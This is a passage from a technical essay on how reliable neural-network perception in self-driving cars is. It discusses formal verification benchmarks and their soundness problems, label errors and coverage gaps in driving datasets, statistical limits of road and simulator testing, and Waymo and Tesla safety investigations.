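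The benchmark closest to the car's task uses a reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2. The benchmark's designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and set the input to 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The car's camera delivers more than 200 times as many. If the car's image were shrunk to a width of 52 pixels, a pedestrian 100 pixels tall would shrink to about five. The property to be proved is also modest. After any permitted change to the image, the network must still output at least one box for the same object with a confidence above a set threshold.

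VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, seems to contradict this. But some of its 18 queries allow only one pixel to change, so most neurons probably stay on or off throughout. We can infer little from a proof for such a query about queries in which every pixel may change. The difficulty of a proof depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of parameters. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) likewise ties the worst-case difficulty to the number of non-linear operations, and states that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice.

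Only one benchmark, contributed by the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, has nearly as many inputs as the car's camera. Its network has 1.2 million inputs and 1.8 million parameters. The benchmark has six instances, with an hour allowed for each. No network in the competition has anywhere near the billions of parameters that perception networks can have.

### When the camera moves

Robustness to independent changes in pixel values is an odd property to prove for the car, because its camera shakes and turns as it moves, which shifts the whole image. A range of pixel values wide enough to include the shifted image would also include an enormous number of images that no camera movement produces. The network would fail on some of those images, so its robustness over that range could not be proved.

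Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, describe the movement itself instead. The team comes from Joby Aviation, an aircraft company, and Safe Intelligence, a verification company. A homography is the transformation that relates two views of the same flat surface. If the camera turns by a rotation R and moves by t, each point of the image moves according to the matrix

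H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

where K contains the focal length and the centre of the image, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is its distance. When the camera only turns, t is zero and both n and d drop out, so the formula then holds for scenes of any shape.

When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel in the middle of the new image takes its value from a point f·tan ψ pixels away in the old one, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one degree corresponds to about 17 pixels. Each pixel's value is now a function of a single angle, and it jumps whenever an edge passes. In one of the paper's examples, a pixel near a traffic sign goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through ten degrees.

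To use this in a verifier, Durand and colleagues need straight lines that certainly stay below and above the function. They compute the pixel value at a number of sample angles and fit a line below the samples. Between samples the line could still rise above the function, which would make the bound unsound. So they calculate how fast the gap between the two can change, at most L per degree. If J₀ and J₁ are the amounts by which the line exceeds the function at two neighbouring samples, w degrees apart, then between them it cannot exceed the function by more than

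(J₀ + J₁)/2 + L·w/2

With J₀ = J₁ = 0, L = 4 and samples 0.01 degrees apart, this limit is 0.02. The program adds samples where the limit is too loose, then lowers the whole line by the largest remaining excess. This makes the line a sound lower bound, and the program finds an upper bound in the same way. The team's adapted version of the verifier VENUS then propagates the bounds through the network.

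Their implementation runs up to 89% faster than earlier work and yields bounds up to 7% tighter. So far, the method has been useful largely for exposing networks that fail. The team used it to find systematic weaknesses to changes of viewpoint in some networks from VNN-COMP, as well as weaknesses in a classifier that determines whether a runway is visible.

The formula assumes that nothing in the scene hides anything else as the camera moves forward or sideways. This assumption suits road markings, traffic signs and runways, but not the woman and the van. As the car advances, parts of her come into view that were not in the earlier image, so rearranging that image's pixels cannot reproduce them.

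A proof can also cover only a tiny camera movement. MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, uses indoor scenes of 32 by 56 pixels and networks with 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters. Its typical queries allow the camera to move by 10 micrometres or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A car at 30 km/h covers 10 micrometres in about a millionth of a second. The queries also let each pixel vary independently within its own range, as in ordinary robustness, so they lose the information that all pixels shift together.

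Verification can cover larger changes when a second network generates the images. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces an image of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Another network estimates the distance from this image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. This resembles the proposal to use a simulator as the specification, except that the simulator is itself a trained network. The proof therefore also assumes that an image generated for 20 metres looks like a vehicle at 20 metres.

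### When "proved" is wrong

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs, and a false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof covers an infinite set of images, so it can't be checked this way. The competition counts a proof as correct if no other tool finds a counterexample.

The developers of α,β-CROWN therefore proposed SoundnessBench. They built networks and properties with hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient-based searches rarely find. In the 2025 version every property was false, so any reported proof indicated a bug. Most benchmarks can't reveal such errors. The vision transformer benchmark, for instance, leaves out nearly all images for which its creators could find a counterexample, so if a tool printed "proved" for every remaining image, the benchmark would rarely expose a mistake.

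SobolBox reports properties as "proved" without proving them. It evaluates the network at many sample points, refines the extreme values it finds, and gives this verdict if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but in 2025 the organisers accepted 1,122 of them and counted 55 of the tool's results as incorrect.

Those numbers come from a scoring in which a counterexample counted only if it violated the property, with no tolerance for error, when the organisers reran the network. Kaulen and colleagues also published a scoring that tolerated an error of one millionth. Under that scoring, incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT, and each tool's accepted proofs fell by the same amount. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no incorrect results in either scoring.

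Some of the rejected proofs may well have been right, because a property can hold exactly while some input comes within a millionth of breaking it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and under their 2026 rules a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

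The organisers needed a tolerance because most verifiers assume exact numbers, while computers run networks on floating-point numbers, often with about seven significant digits. Every operation may introduce a small error, and the result can depend on the order of additions. The 2025 organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another.

Manino and colleagues use a single neuron to show how rounding can invalidate a proof. SoftSign, an alternative to ReLU, computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that the function never decreases in exact arithmetic therefore doesn't hold for the program that runs. The difference here is tiny, but they say that accumulated rounding in real networks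 is large enough to invalidate many proofs.

One remedy is to verify the program code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% and an incorrect one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. PyRAT instead includes rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

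Researchers are also working on verifiers that write out each proof so that a much smaller program can check it. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Such a checker would catch most bugs in the verifier, but if it calculates with exact numbers, it would still miss the rounding errors the network makes when it runs. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving slightly more than they need, such as a pedestrian score of at least 0.51 when the braking software requires 0.5. The margin has to be larger than the accumulated error, and a guaranteed limit on that error depends on the car's code and processor.

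## How do flaws in training data limit reliability?

A verifier takes a network's weights as given, but those weights are learned from labelled images, and the images or their labels may be flawed. Labels may be wrong or missing, for example if annotators drew no boxes around people who are mostly hidden. The images may leave out some situations, such as a person stepping out from behind a van at dusk. They may also contain accidental correlations. If nearly all the pedestrians are on zebra crossings, the network may respond to the stripes as much as to the people. Finally, the images may differ from the conditions in which the car drives, a problem called distribution shift, as when they show German streets in summer but the car drives through a Norwegian winter. These flaws arise in different ways and need different remedies.

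### Random and systematic label errors

Training pushes the score for an object towards the average label of all objects that look similar to the network. Take a group of similar objects, and let q be the share that annotators labelled as pedestrians. If the network gives them all the score s, the most common loss function averages

−q·ln s − (1 − q)·ln(1 − s)

which is smallest when s = q.

Suppose annotators overlook one pedestrian in ten purely by chance. Then q is 0.9 for every kind of pedestrian, and with enough images the network learns a score of about 0.9 instead of 1. The braking software's threshold is 0.5, so these errors do no harm.

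Suppose annotators label nearly every fully visible pedestrian, but only 41% of those who show no more than a shoulder and a leg. A network that has learned these labels perfectly will give such a fragment a score of 0.41, and the braking software will discard it. Training on more images labelled the same way would only bring the score closer to 0.41. Because such fragments are rare, the overall share of missing boxes could be far below the 10% that did no harm.

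### What wrong labels do to a test score

Engineers also use labels to measure accuracy. If there are two possible labels and each is flipped independently with probability e, a network with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers cases where the network and the label are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and therefore agree. With e = 3%, networks with true accuracies of 99% and 99.9% score 96.06% and 96.91%. The scores differ by less than one percentage point, although the first network makes ten times as many mistakes as the second.

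A large test set can still show which of the two is better. To find out how good it is, engineers have to solve for a:

a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e)

Estimating true accuracy with this formula requires knowing e very precisely. A measured accuracy of 96.91% means a true accuracy of 99.9% if e is 3%, but 99.4% if e is 2.5%. If e is 3.1%, the formula gives slightly more than 100%.

Systematic errors in test labels can make a worse network score higher than a better one. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network scores 97%, while a network that has learned to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

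### Audits of image collections

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Their method, confident learning, uses a network's predictions on data it was not trained on to estimate how often items of one class are labelled as another, then flags the most doubtful labels. Five crowd workers checked each flagged item (or each item in a sample, for the largest sets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and for the photograph collection ImageNet the figure was 5.8%. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the method did not flag.

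Most of the errors were systematic. On the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the human-corrected labels less often. The corrections did not change the networks' overall ranking, but Northcutt and colleagues calculated that somewhat more errors would have made a small network the better choice.

Each picture in those image sets has one label, but in street images annotators can also overlook an object. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had several annotators look for every pedestrian in each of 1,497 images from KITTI, a collection recorded from a car. For each bounding box, 11 people then judged whether it contained a real human, and another 11 judged what that human was doing.

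The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. Even after leaving out unclear cases, people less than 25 pixels tall, and regions that KITTI marks as "don't care", the team found 97 pedestrians with no box and 109 with a badly placed one. They put the miss rate at 18%, or 49% without these exclusions. Only 42 of the 97 pedestrians with no box were at least 40 pixels tall. A pedestrian within braking distance at 30 km/h would be much taller than that, so most of the unlabelled pedestrians were probably too far away to matter to an emergency brake at that speed.

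*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to more classes and three further collections. Experts then reviewed 500 or 600 images from each collection to estimate how many visible objects lacked labels before and after the relabelling.

| Collection | Objects without a label, original | After relabelling | Clear objects at least 40 pixels tall that had no label, relative to all original labels |
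|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

The 41.5% for KITTI includes the "don't care" regions, where the original annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled. After three rounds of searching, 4% to 12% of visible objects still had no label.

The new labels considerably changed the detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed objects and false alarms. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, dropped from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, a general detector that takes the names of the objects to find as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This reversed their order on KITTI, although the paper describes rankings as largely stable across the four collections. The detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned which objects its original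 labels leave out.

Labels that give positions in metres can have systematic errors. Annotators often draw these labels as boxes around objects in data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds per turn, during which a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. Driving datasets nevertheless give all boxes in a turn the same timestamp. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) fitted physically plausible paths to the laser points in ten sequences from each of three datasets. The original boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error grew with speed. The boxes tended to be too far ahead in one dataset and too far behind in the other two.

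Randomly shifting one collection's test boxes by amounts similar to those measured in its ten fastest sequences lowered a detector's average precision from 30.5 to 26.0. That drop is larger than the detector's 2.3-point lead over an earlier one. The shifts may be too large for the collection as a whole, because they are based on its fastest sequences. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is hardly affected, since she moves only 14 cm in 100 milliseconds.

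### When no single label is right

Some labels have no single correct value. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels but agreed on a replacement for only 1,428. Both the old and the proposed label fitted in 597 cases, neither fitted in 293, and the workers reached no majority in 598.

Unclear instructions cause part of the disagreement. A participant in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) recalled that at first "it wasn't clear how to annotate in cases where visibility was poor". But disagreement remains even with written rules. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) concerns photographs graded by how much cloud hides the view. After three months, the annotator whose labels served as the reference regraded 232 photographs and changed 54% of the labels. Most changes were to a neighbouring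 grade, so the labels would have been more consistent on a coarser scale.

For the driving benchmark *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three reviewers listed the combinations of speed and steering they considered acceptable in a scene with an obstacle. When the obstacle was a person or an animal, their lists differed in 21% of cases, though a single extra option counted as a difference.

Engineers can store the share of annotators who chose each class, known as a soft label, instead of forcing a decision. If six out of eleven call the shoulder and leg a pedestrian, the soft label is 0.55. This records the annotators' disagreement, which a yes or a no does not, but it is still imprecise. In the 2025 KITTI audit, eleven answers left a 95% confidence interval 0.41 wide on average, and it took about 48 answers to narrow it to 0.24. The braking software also still needs a threshold, so somebody has to decide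 whether the car should brake for something that half the annotators consider a person.

### Finding and correcting label errors

Careful relabelling is slow. The 2025 KITTI audit took nearly four minutes of annotators' time per box. A simpler process, which asked people only "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

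Software can narrow the search by comparing a detector's predictions with the labels and flagging the differences for people to check. This finds only objects that the detector reports. On KITTI, up to 66% of the label errors went unnoticed. In the 2026 audit of four collections, the best method simply ranked the differences by the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and 72% of what it flagged was not an error. More elaborate methods, which had done well on artificially damaged labels, performed worse. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports better results than earlier methods on real errors too, but Penquitt and colleagues did not include its method in their comparison.

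Some labeling errors are detectable without looking at the images because the labels break a rule, such as a limit on the size of a bounding box. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) found 35,931 errors this way, about 2% of the entries checked, in a railway dataset that people had already inspected by hand.

### Situations missing from the data

Even perfect labels don't help with situations missing from the training data. Engineers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the road, weather, light and speed conditions in which the system has to work. But *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation.

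Suppose engineers describe each scene by ten factors, such as light, rain, clothing and how much of the pedestrian is visible, and each factor has four possible values. This gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Factors such as light are continuous, so the engineers must divide them into ranges. Using eight ranges instead of four for every factor multiplies the combinations by 1,024.

Some combinations of conditions need no examples because they are impossible or harmless. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. If the aircraft will pass each other within seconds, only small differences in altitude can still lead to a collision. Excluding impossible and harmless combinations reduced the number to be covered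 by about 60%. The method requires at least one example of every remaining combination and lists those without one so that engineers can create the missing examples. However, this system has only five inputs, far fewer than the factors in a street scene.

Engineers can settle for a collection of images that covers every pair of values. Ten factors with four values each have 720 pairs. Each image contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. The idea comes from software testing, where most failures depend on only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. A collection that covers all pairs must include a van at dusk, dark clothing at dusk, and someone in dark clothing near a van, but it may not include all three in the same image.

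The guarantee also depends on how engineers define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. If engineers list 20 kinds of weather and 20 kinds of pedestrian, complete pairwise coverage takes 400 images. If they split each list into a factor with five values and one with four, complete pairwise coverage takes only 25.

A network can still get cases wrong when its training data covers them. Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee. If one image in a million shows a person behind a van at dusk, the dataset includes that situation, but the image has almost no influence on the average loss.

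Collecting more images at random fills gaps in the training data inefficiently. If a situation occurs in one image in a million, a million independent images have a 37% chance of missing it, and two million still have a 14% chance. Video is worse because neighbouring images are nearly identical, and a million images at thirty a second cover only nine hours of driving. More data of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, using all the labels instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

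Choosing training images for the combinations they add may work better. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) selected training sets this way in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* and obtained robust networks, but their images were handwritten digits.

### Accidental correlations

A network can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. Suppose 95% of the images with a pedestrian show a zebra crossing, and only 5% of the others do. The rule "crossing means pedestrian" is then right for 95% of the images, whatever share of them contain pedestrians. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and stripes are easier to detect than people, so the network may learn to treat a crossing as evidence of a pedestrian. Even if it relies on crossings only partly, their absence lowers the pedestrian score, which can make it miss someone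 who steps out where there is no crossing.

Testing on held-back images from the same recordings doesn't reveal the problem, since pedestrians in those images are on crossings too. Engineers can instead change the suspected cue and leave everything else as it is. *CoLT-Drive* does this with pairs of images that show the same obstacle and road, one with the full traffic and one with the background vehicles removed. A model that does much worse without the other vehicles was probably relying on them. Engineers could likewise erase the crossing under a pedestrian and see whether the score drops. These tests cover only correlations that somebody already suspects.

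### When use differs from training

Overall error rates depend on how often each condition occurs. If a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and a tenth of the test images were taken at night, the overall miss rate is 1.9%. In a northern winter, when half the driving is in the dark, the same network misses 5.5%. Engineers who know both rates can calculate this in advance, but not for conditions missing from the test images.

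Kaulen and colleagues describe a network for the verification competition. Its developers trained it on German traffic signs and also tested it on Belgian and Chinese ones.

| Signs | Accuracy | Errors per 100 signs |
|---|---|---|
| German | 96.45% | 3.6 |
| Belgian | 88.17% | 11.8 |
| Chinese | 81.50% | 18.5 |

These figures understate the difficulty of using the network abroad, because the developers kept only the kinds of sign that also exist in the German collection (23 of the 62 Belgian kinds and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones). The network cannot classify any of the other kinds correctly. A second network did slightly worse on German signs, at 95.28%, but better on Chinese ones, at 83.90%, so accuracy on German signs did not show which network would work better in China.

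The competition's robustness queries for these networks all start from German test images, so the proofs don't apply to signs in Belgium or China.

A proof can cover a shift if a second network generates it, as with the generated images of a vehicle ahead. In another competition benchmark, a network slants handwritten digits by varying amounts, and the proof covers only that kind of shift.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

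A car could also carry a component that raises an alarm when an image is unlike the training data. One simple design stores the values that the training images produce in an inner layer of the network. It compares a new image's values with the nearest stored ones and raises the alarm if the distance between them exceeds a set limit. If 1% of ordinary images exceed that limit, a camera that takes thirty images a second triggers a false alarm about every three seconds. Even a rate of one in 100,000 means roughly one false alarm an hour. A higher limit reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through.

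Such a detector might flag heavy snow or a foreign sign, but it would do little about the other flaws. If the training images contain many shoulders next to vans, all without boxes, the woman's shoulder won't look unusual. A street without a crossing isn't unusual either, even if the network relies on crossings.

Engineers can leave out the extra component and treat a low score from the network itself as a warning, but the 2026 audit gives a reason for caution. Penquitt and colleagues took COCO objects that six detectors had located correctly and compared the detectors' class probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each class. Between 25% and 75% of the probability would have to move to a different class for the two to agree. This result concerns ambiguous objects, not unfamiliar ones, but it shows that a detector's confidence can be a poor guide to how clear an object is.

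### What standards and law ask of data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases and gaps. The article applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through their own product laws, which must take its requirements into account. In response, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

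Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, developers should set requirements for their datasets, analyse how flaws in the data could cause harm, check the data against those requirements, and maintain the data while the system is in use.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) summarises EASA's existing guidance on machine learning. Developers must state requirements for the completeness and representativeness of their data and record where the data came from. The test data must cover the whole operational design domain. Data is representative if it follows the distribution prescribed for the inputs, and developers are expected to check this with statistical tests. For completeness, they are expected to cover pairs of conditions. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds.

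Neither property can be checked without a formal description of the domain. Completeness needs a list of factors and their values, and representativeness needs a target distribution for each factor. Stefani and colleagues suggest taking the distribution from real recordings if possible, and otherwise from simulation, statistical assumptions or expert judgement. They then compare it with the data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

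D = Σ P·ln(P/Q)

where P is the target share of each range of values and Q its share in the data. They rate results below 0.05 as excellent and below 0.15 as good, and stress that these are not regulatory limits.

This measure gives little weight to missing rare conditions. The formula would give infinity for any real driving condition that never occurs in the data, so the team assigns empty ranges a share of one millionth. A missing condition that makes up 0.1% of real driving then gives a D of 0.006, which counts as excellent, and one that makes up 1% gives 0.08, which counts as good. The separate completeness check would expose both gaps if the conditions are on the list.

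The team also compares one factor at a time. If half the images were taken at night and half contain pedestrians, both shares can match their targets even though every pedestrian appears by day. Checking pairs of factors would reveal this. But data can pass both the representativeness check and the pair check without showing anyone in dark clothing near a van at dusk.

None of these checks can expose a problem with a factor that nobody listed. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a measure that can reveal some omissions. In addition to measuring how much of the domain the recordings cover, engineers can measure how much of the recorded driving fits any category on their list. All these checks also require a record of the conditions in each image, such as the light, the rain and how much of each person is visible. The people or other networks that supply this record also make labelling errors.

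## Can testing take the place of proof?

A track test gives engineers an upper limit on how often the car fails, and the strength of that limit depends on the number of trials. The test proves nothing about untested cases.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the car fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

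The right-hand side falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. If p were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

If the car with the camera completes 300 runs of the obstructed-pedestrian test without touching the mannequin, its failure rate in that test is below 1%. The engineers would need three million such runs to show that the rate is below one in a million.

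Road deaths are so rare that comparing the death rates of driverless cars and human drivers takes an enormous amount of test driving. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match that rate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the result as 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

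Estimating the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. The uncertainty in a count of k deaths is roughly 1.96/√k of the count, so an estimate accurate to 20% needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant accepts the calculation but asks why it assumes only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years.

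Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). If each drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about ten months.

### How real fleets break the assumptions

The formula treats every mile as an independent trial, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Five similar events had occurred in Phoenix on a single day in April. These twelve events are closer to two repeated failures than to twelve independent ones. Miles without failures aren't independent either. A fleet can drive for months without meeting a badly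 marked lane closure, and those months provide almost no evidence of how it would handle one.

A test record also applies only while driving conditions stay the same. Suppose one mile in a thousand is foggy. A record of 275 million miles without a death then includes 275,000 miles in fog, which shows only that the death rate in fog is below about one per 92,000 miles. If the fleet moves to a coast where fog is ten times as common, its overall death rate could be nearly ten times the limit the record established.

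Finally, the software must not change during the test, and developers change it all the time. Strictly, every update resets the mileage count to zero. The imagined fleet of 100,000 cars covers 625 million miles a year, so it would have to run one version for more than five months to reach 275 million. With monthly updates, each version would cover about 52 million miles, and driving them without a death would show only that the rate is below 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate.

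Mileage driven on an old software version can't show that a new version is at least as safe. In November 2025, Waymo finished a software update that was meant to stop its cars from passing school buses with their stop signs out. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it.

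### What fleet mileage does establish

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so fleet data can already support claims about them. In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92% less frequent for Waymo, and those that injured a cyclist were 82% less frequent. The team works for Waymo, and the human figures need correcting for unreported crashes, but only very large errors in these corrections could remove a difference of 92%.

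The same mileage is too small to support a conclusion about deaths. Human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a record with no deaths would be unsurprising even if Waymo's cars were no safer. The data also end in January 2025, before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so they include none of the lane closures that led to the 2026 recalls.

Tesla has less evidence. It reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The 3/n formula gives an upper bound of about one injury per million miles. The mileage total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board. The service keeps to slow streets and car parks, so its record cannot support a claim about highways.

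### Searching for failures in a simulator

Engineers can create hard cases in a simulator instead of waiting for them to turn up on the road. *Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2019) presents a programming language for this purpose. A Scenic program specifies what a scene contains and which details may vary. For the running example, it could place the van between 15 and 40 metres ahead, let the woman walk at 3 to 8 km/h, vary the height of the sun, and require that the van hides her at the start. Each run of the program draws one set of values, and the simulator produces the corresponding scene.

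Scenic's designers used it to generate images in which one car partly hides another. Replacing a small share of a detector's training images with these made the detector better at finding partly hidden cars.

VerifAI, a toolkit by largely the same researchers, adds a search. It runs the whole loop of camera, network, controller and vehicle on a scene, then computes how close the run came to violating the specification. For G(dist > 0) this margin is the smallest distance between car and woman during the run:

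ρ = min over t of dist(t)

If ρ is 1.8 metres with the sun high and 0.9 metres with the sun lower, the search tries an even lower sun. When ρ reaches zero, the car has hit her and the search has found a counterexample. VerifAI stores the failing scenes in a table, so engineers can look for what the scenes have in common and use them to generate new training images.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues applied the toolkit to an experimental Boeing system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020). A neural network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line from camera images, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The team varied the time of day, the clouds and the aircraft's starting position in the flight simulator X-Plane. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line,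 and some in which it left the runway. They sorted the failures into types and ran further tests to confirm the causes. They then used these results to help choose images for retraining the network, which eliminated several types of failure and improved the steering overall.

### When the search finds nothing

Unlike a proof, a search checks only the scenes it runs. Suppose the car fails in one scene in a million, when a woman's coat nearly matches a van's paint under a low sun. A test of ten thousand random scenes has about a 1% chance of including a failure.

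A guided search does better if the margin shrinks gradually as the scene approaches the failure. It has little advantage if the car stops 1.8 metres short for every coat colour except a narrow range, because the results from neighbouring scenes don't indicate where that range is.

Guided searches also lack the statistical guarantee of random testing. If engineers draw scenes at random from the Scenic program and none fails, the 3/n limit holds for scenes drawn from that program. In a guided search, each scene depends on the results of earlier ones, so the trials are not independent and the limit doesn't apply. Even random testing gives a failure rate only for the mixture of vans, walkers and weather that the programmer specified, which may be very different from the mixture on a street.

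Simulated images add another error. Let δ be the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between the simulator and the road. Then

p_real ≤ p_sim + δ

Three million simulated runs without a failure show that p_sim is below one in a million. If δ is one in a thousand, the bound on the failure rate on real roads is only about one in a thousand, and further simulation cannot improve it. To measure δ, engineers need recordings from real streets, which brings back the problem of collecting enough of them.

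A network may also fail in simulation on a shadow that could not occur in reality, and retraining it to handle that shadow does not improve its performance on the road. In Boeing's case, the retraining images and the later tests both came from X-Plane, so the improvement was measured only in that simulator.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Regulators have recorded failures that neither simulation nor test driving prevented. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and needs an attentive driver. It upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis.

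When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could not see well and warn the driver. In the crashes reviewed, this software either did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

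The file also casts doubt on failure counts. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. These labels are on crash records, not training images, but they affect any statistic based on those records. If half of all failures go unrecorded, a record with no failures is only evidence that the failure rate is below 6/n.

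In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence about the warning software itself. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires Tesla to state how many training, validation and test images it used, and how many show fog, glare or dust. Tesla must also count the software's correct warnings, false warnings and misses, and say whether changes made to reduce needless braking caused the system to miss more real hazards. Tesla had until 12 August to answer.

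The inquiry was still open when *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) described it after a crash in California on 13 October. Outsiders have little information with which to judge for themselves. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further deaths listed in federal records that are partly redacted.

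### Waymo's flooded road

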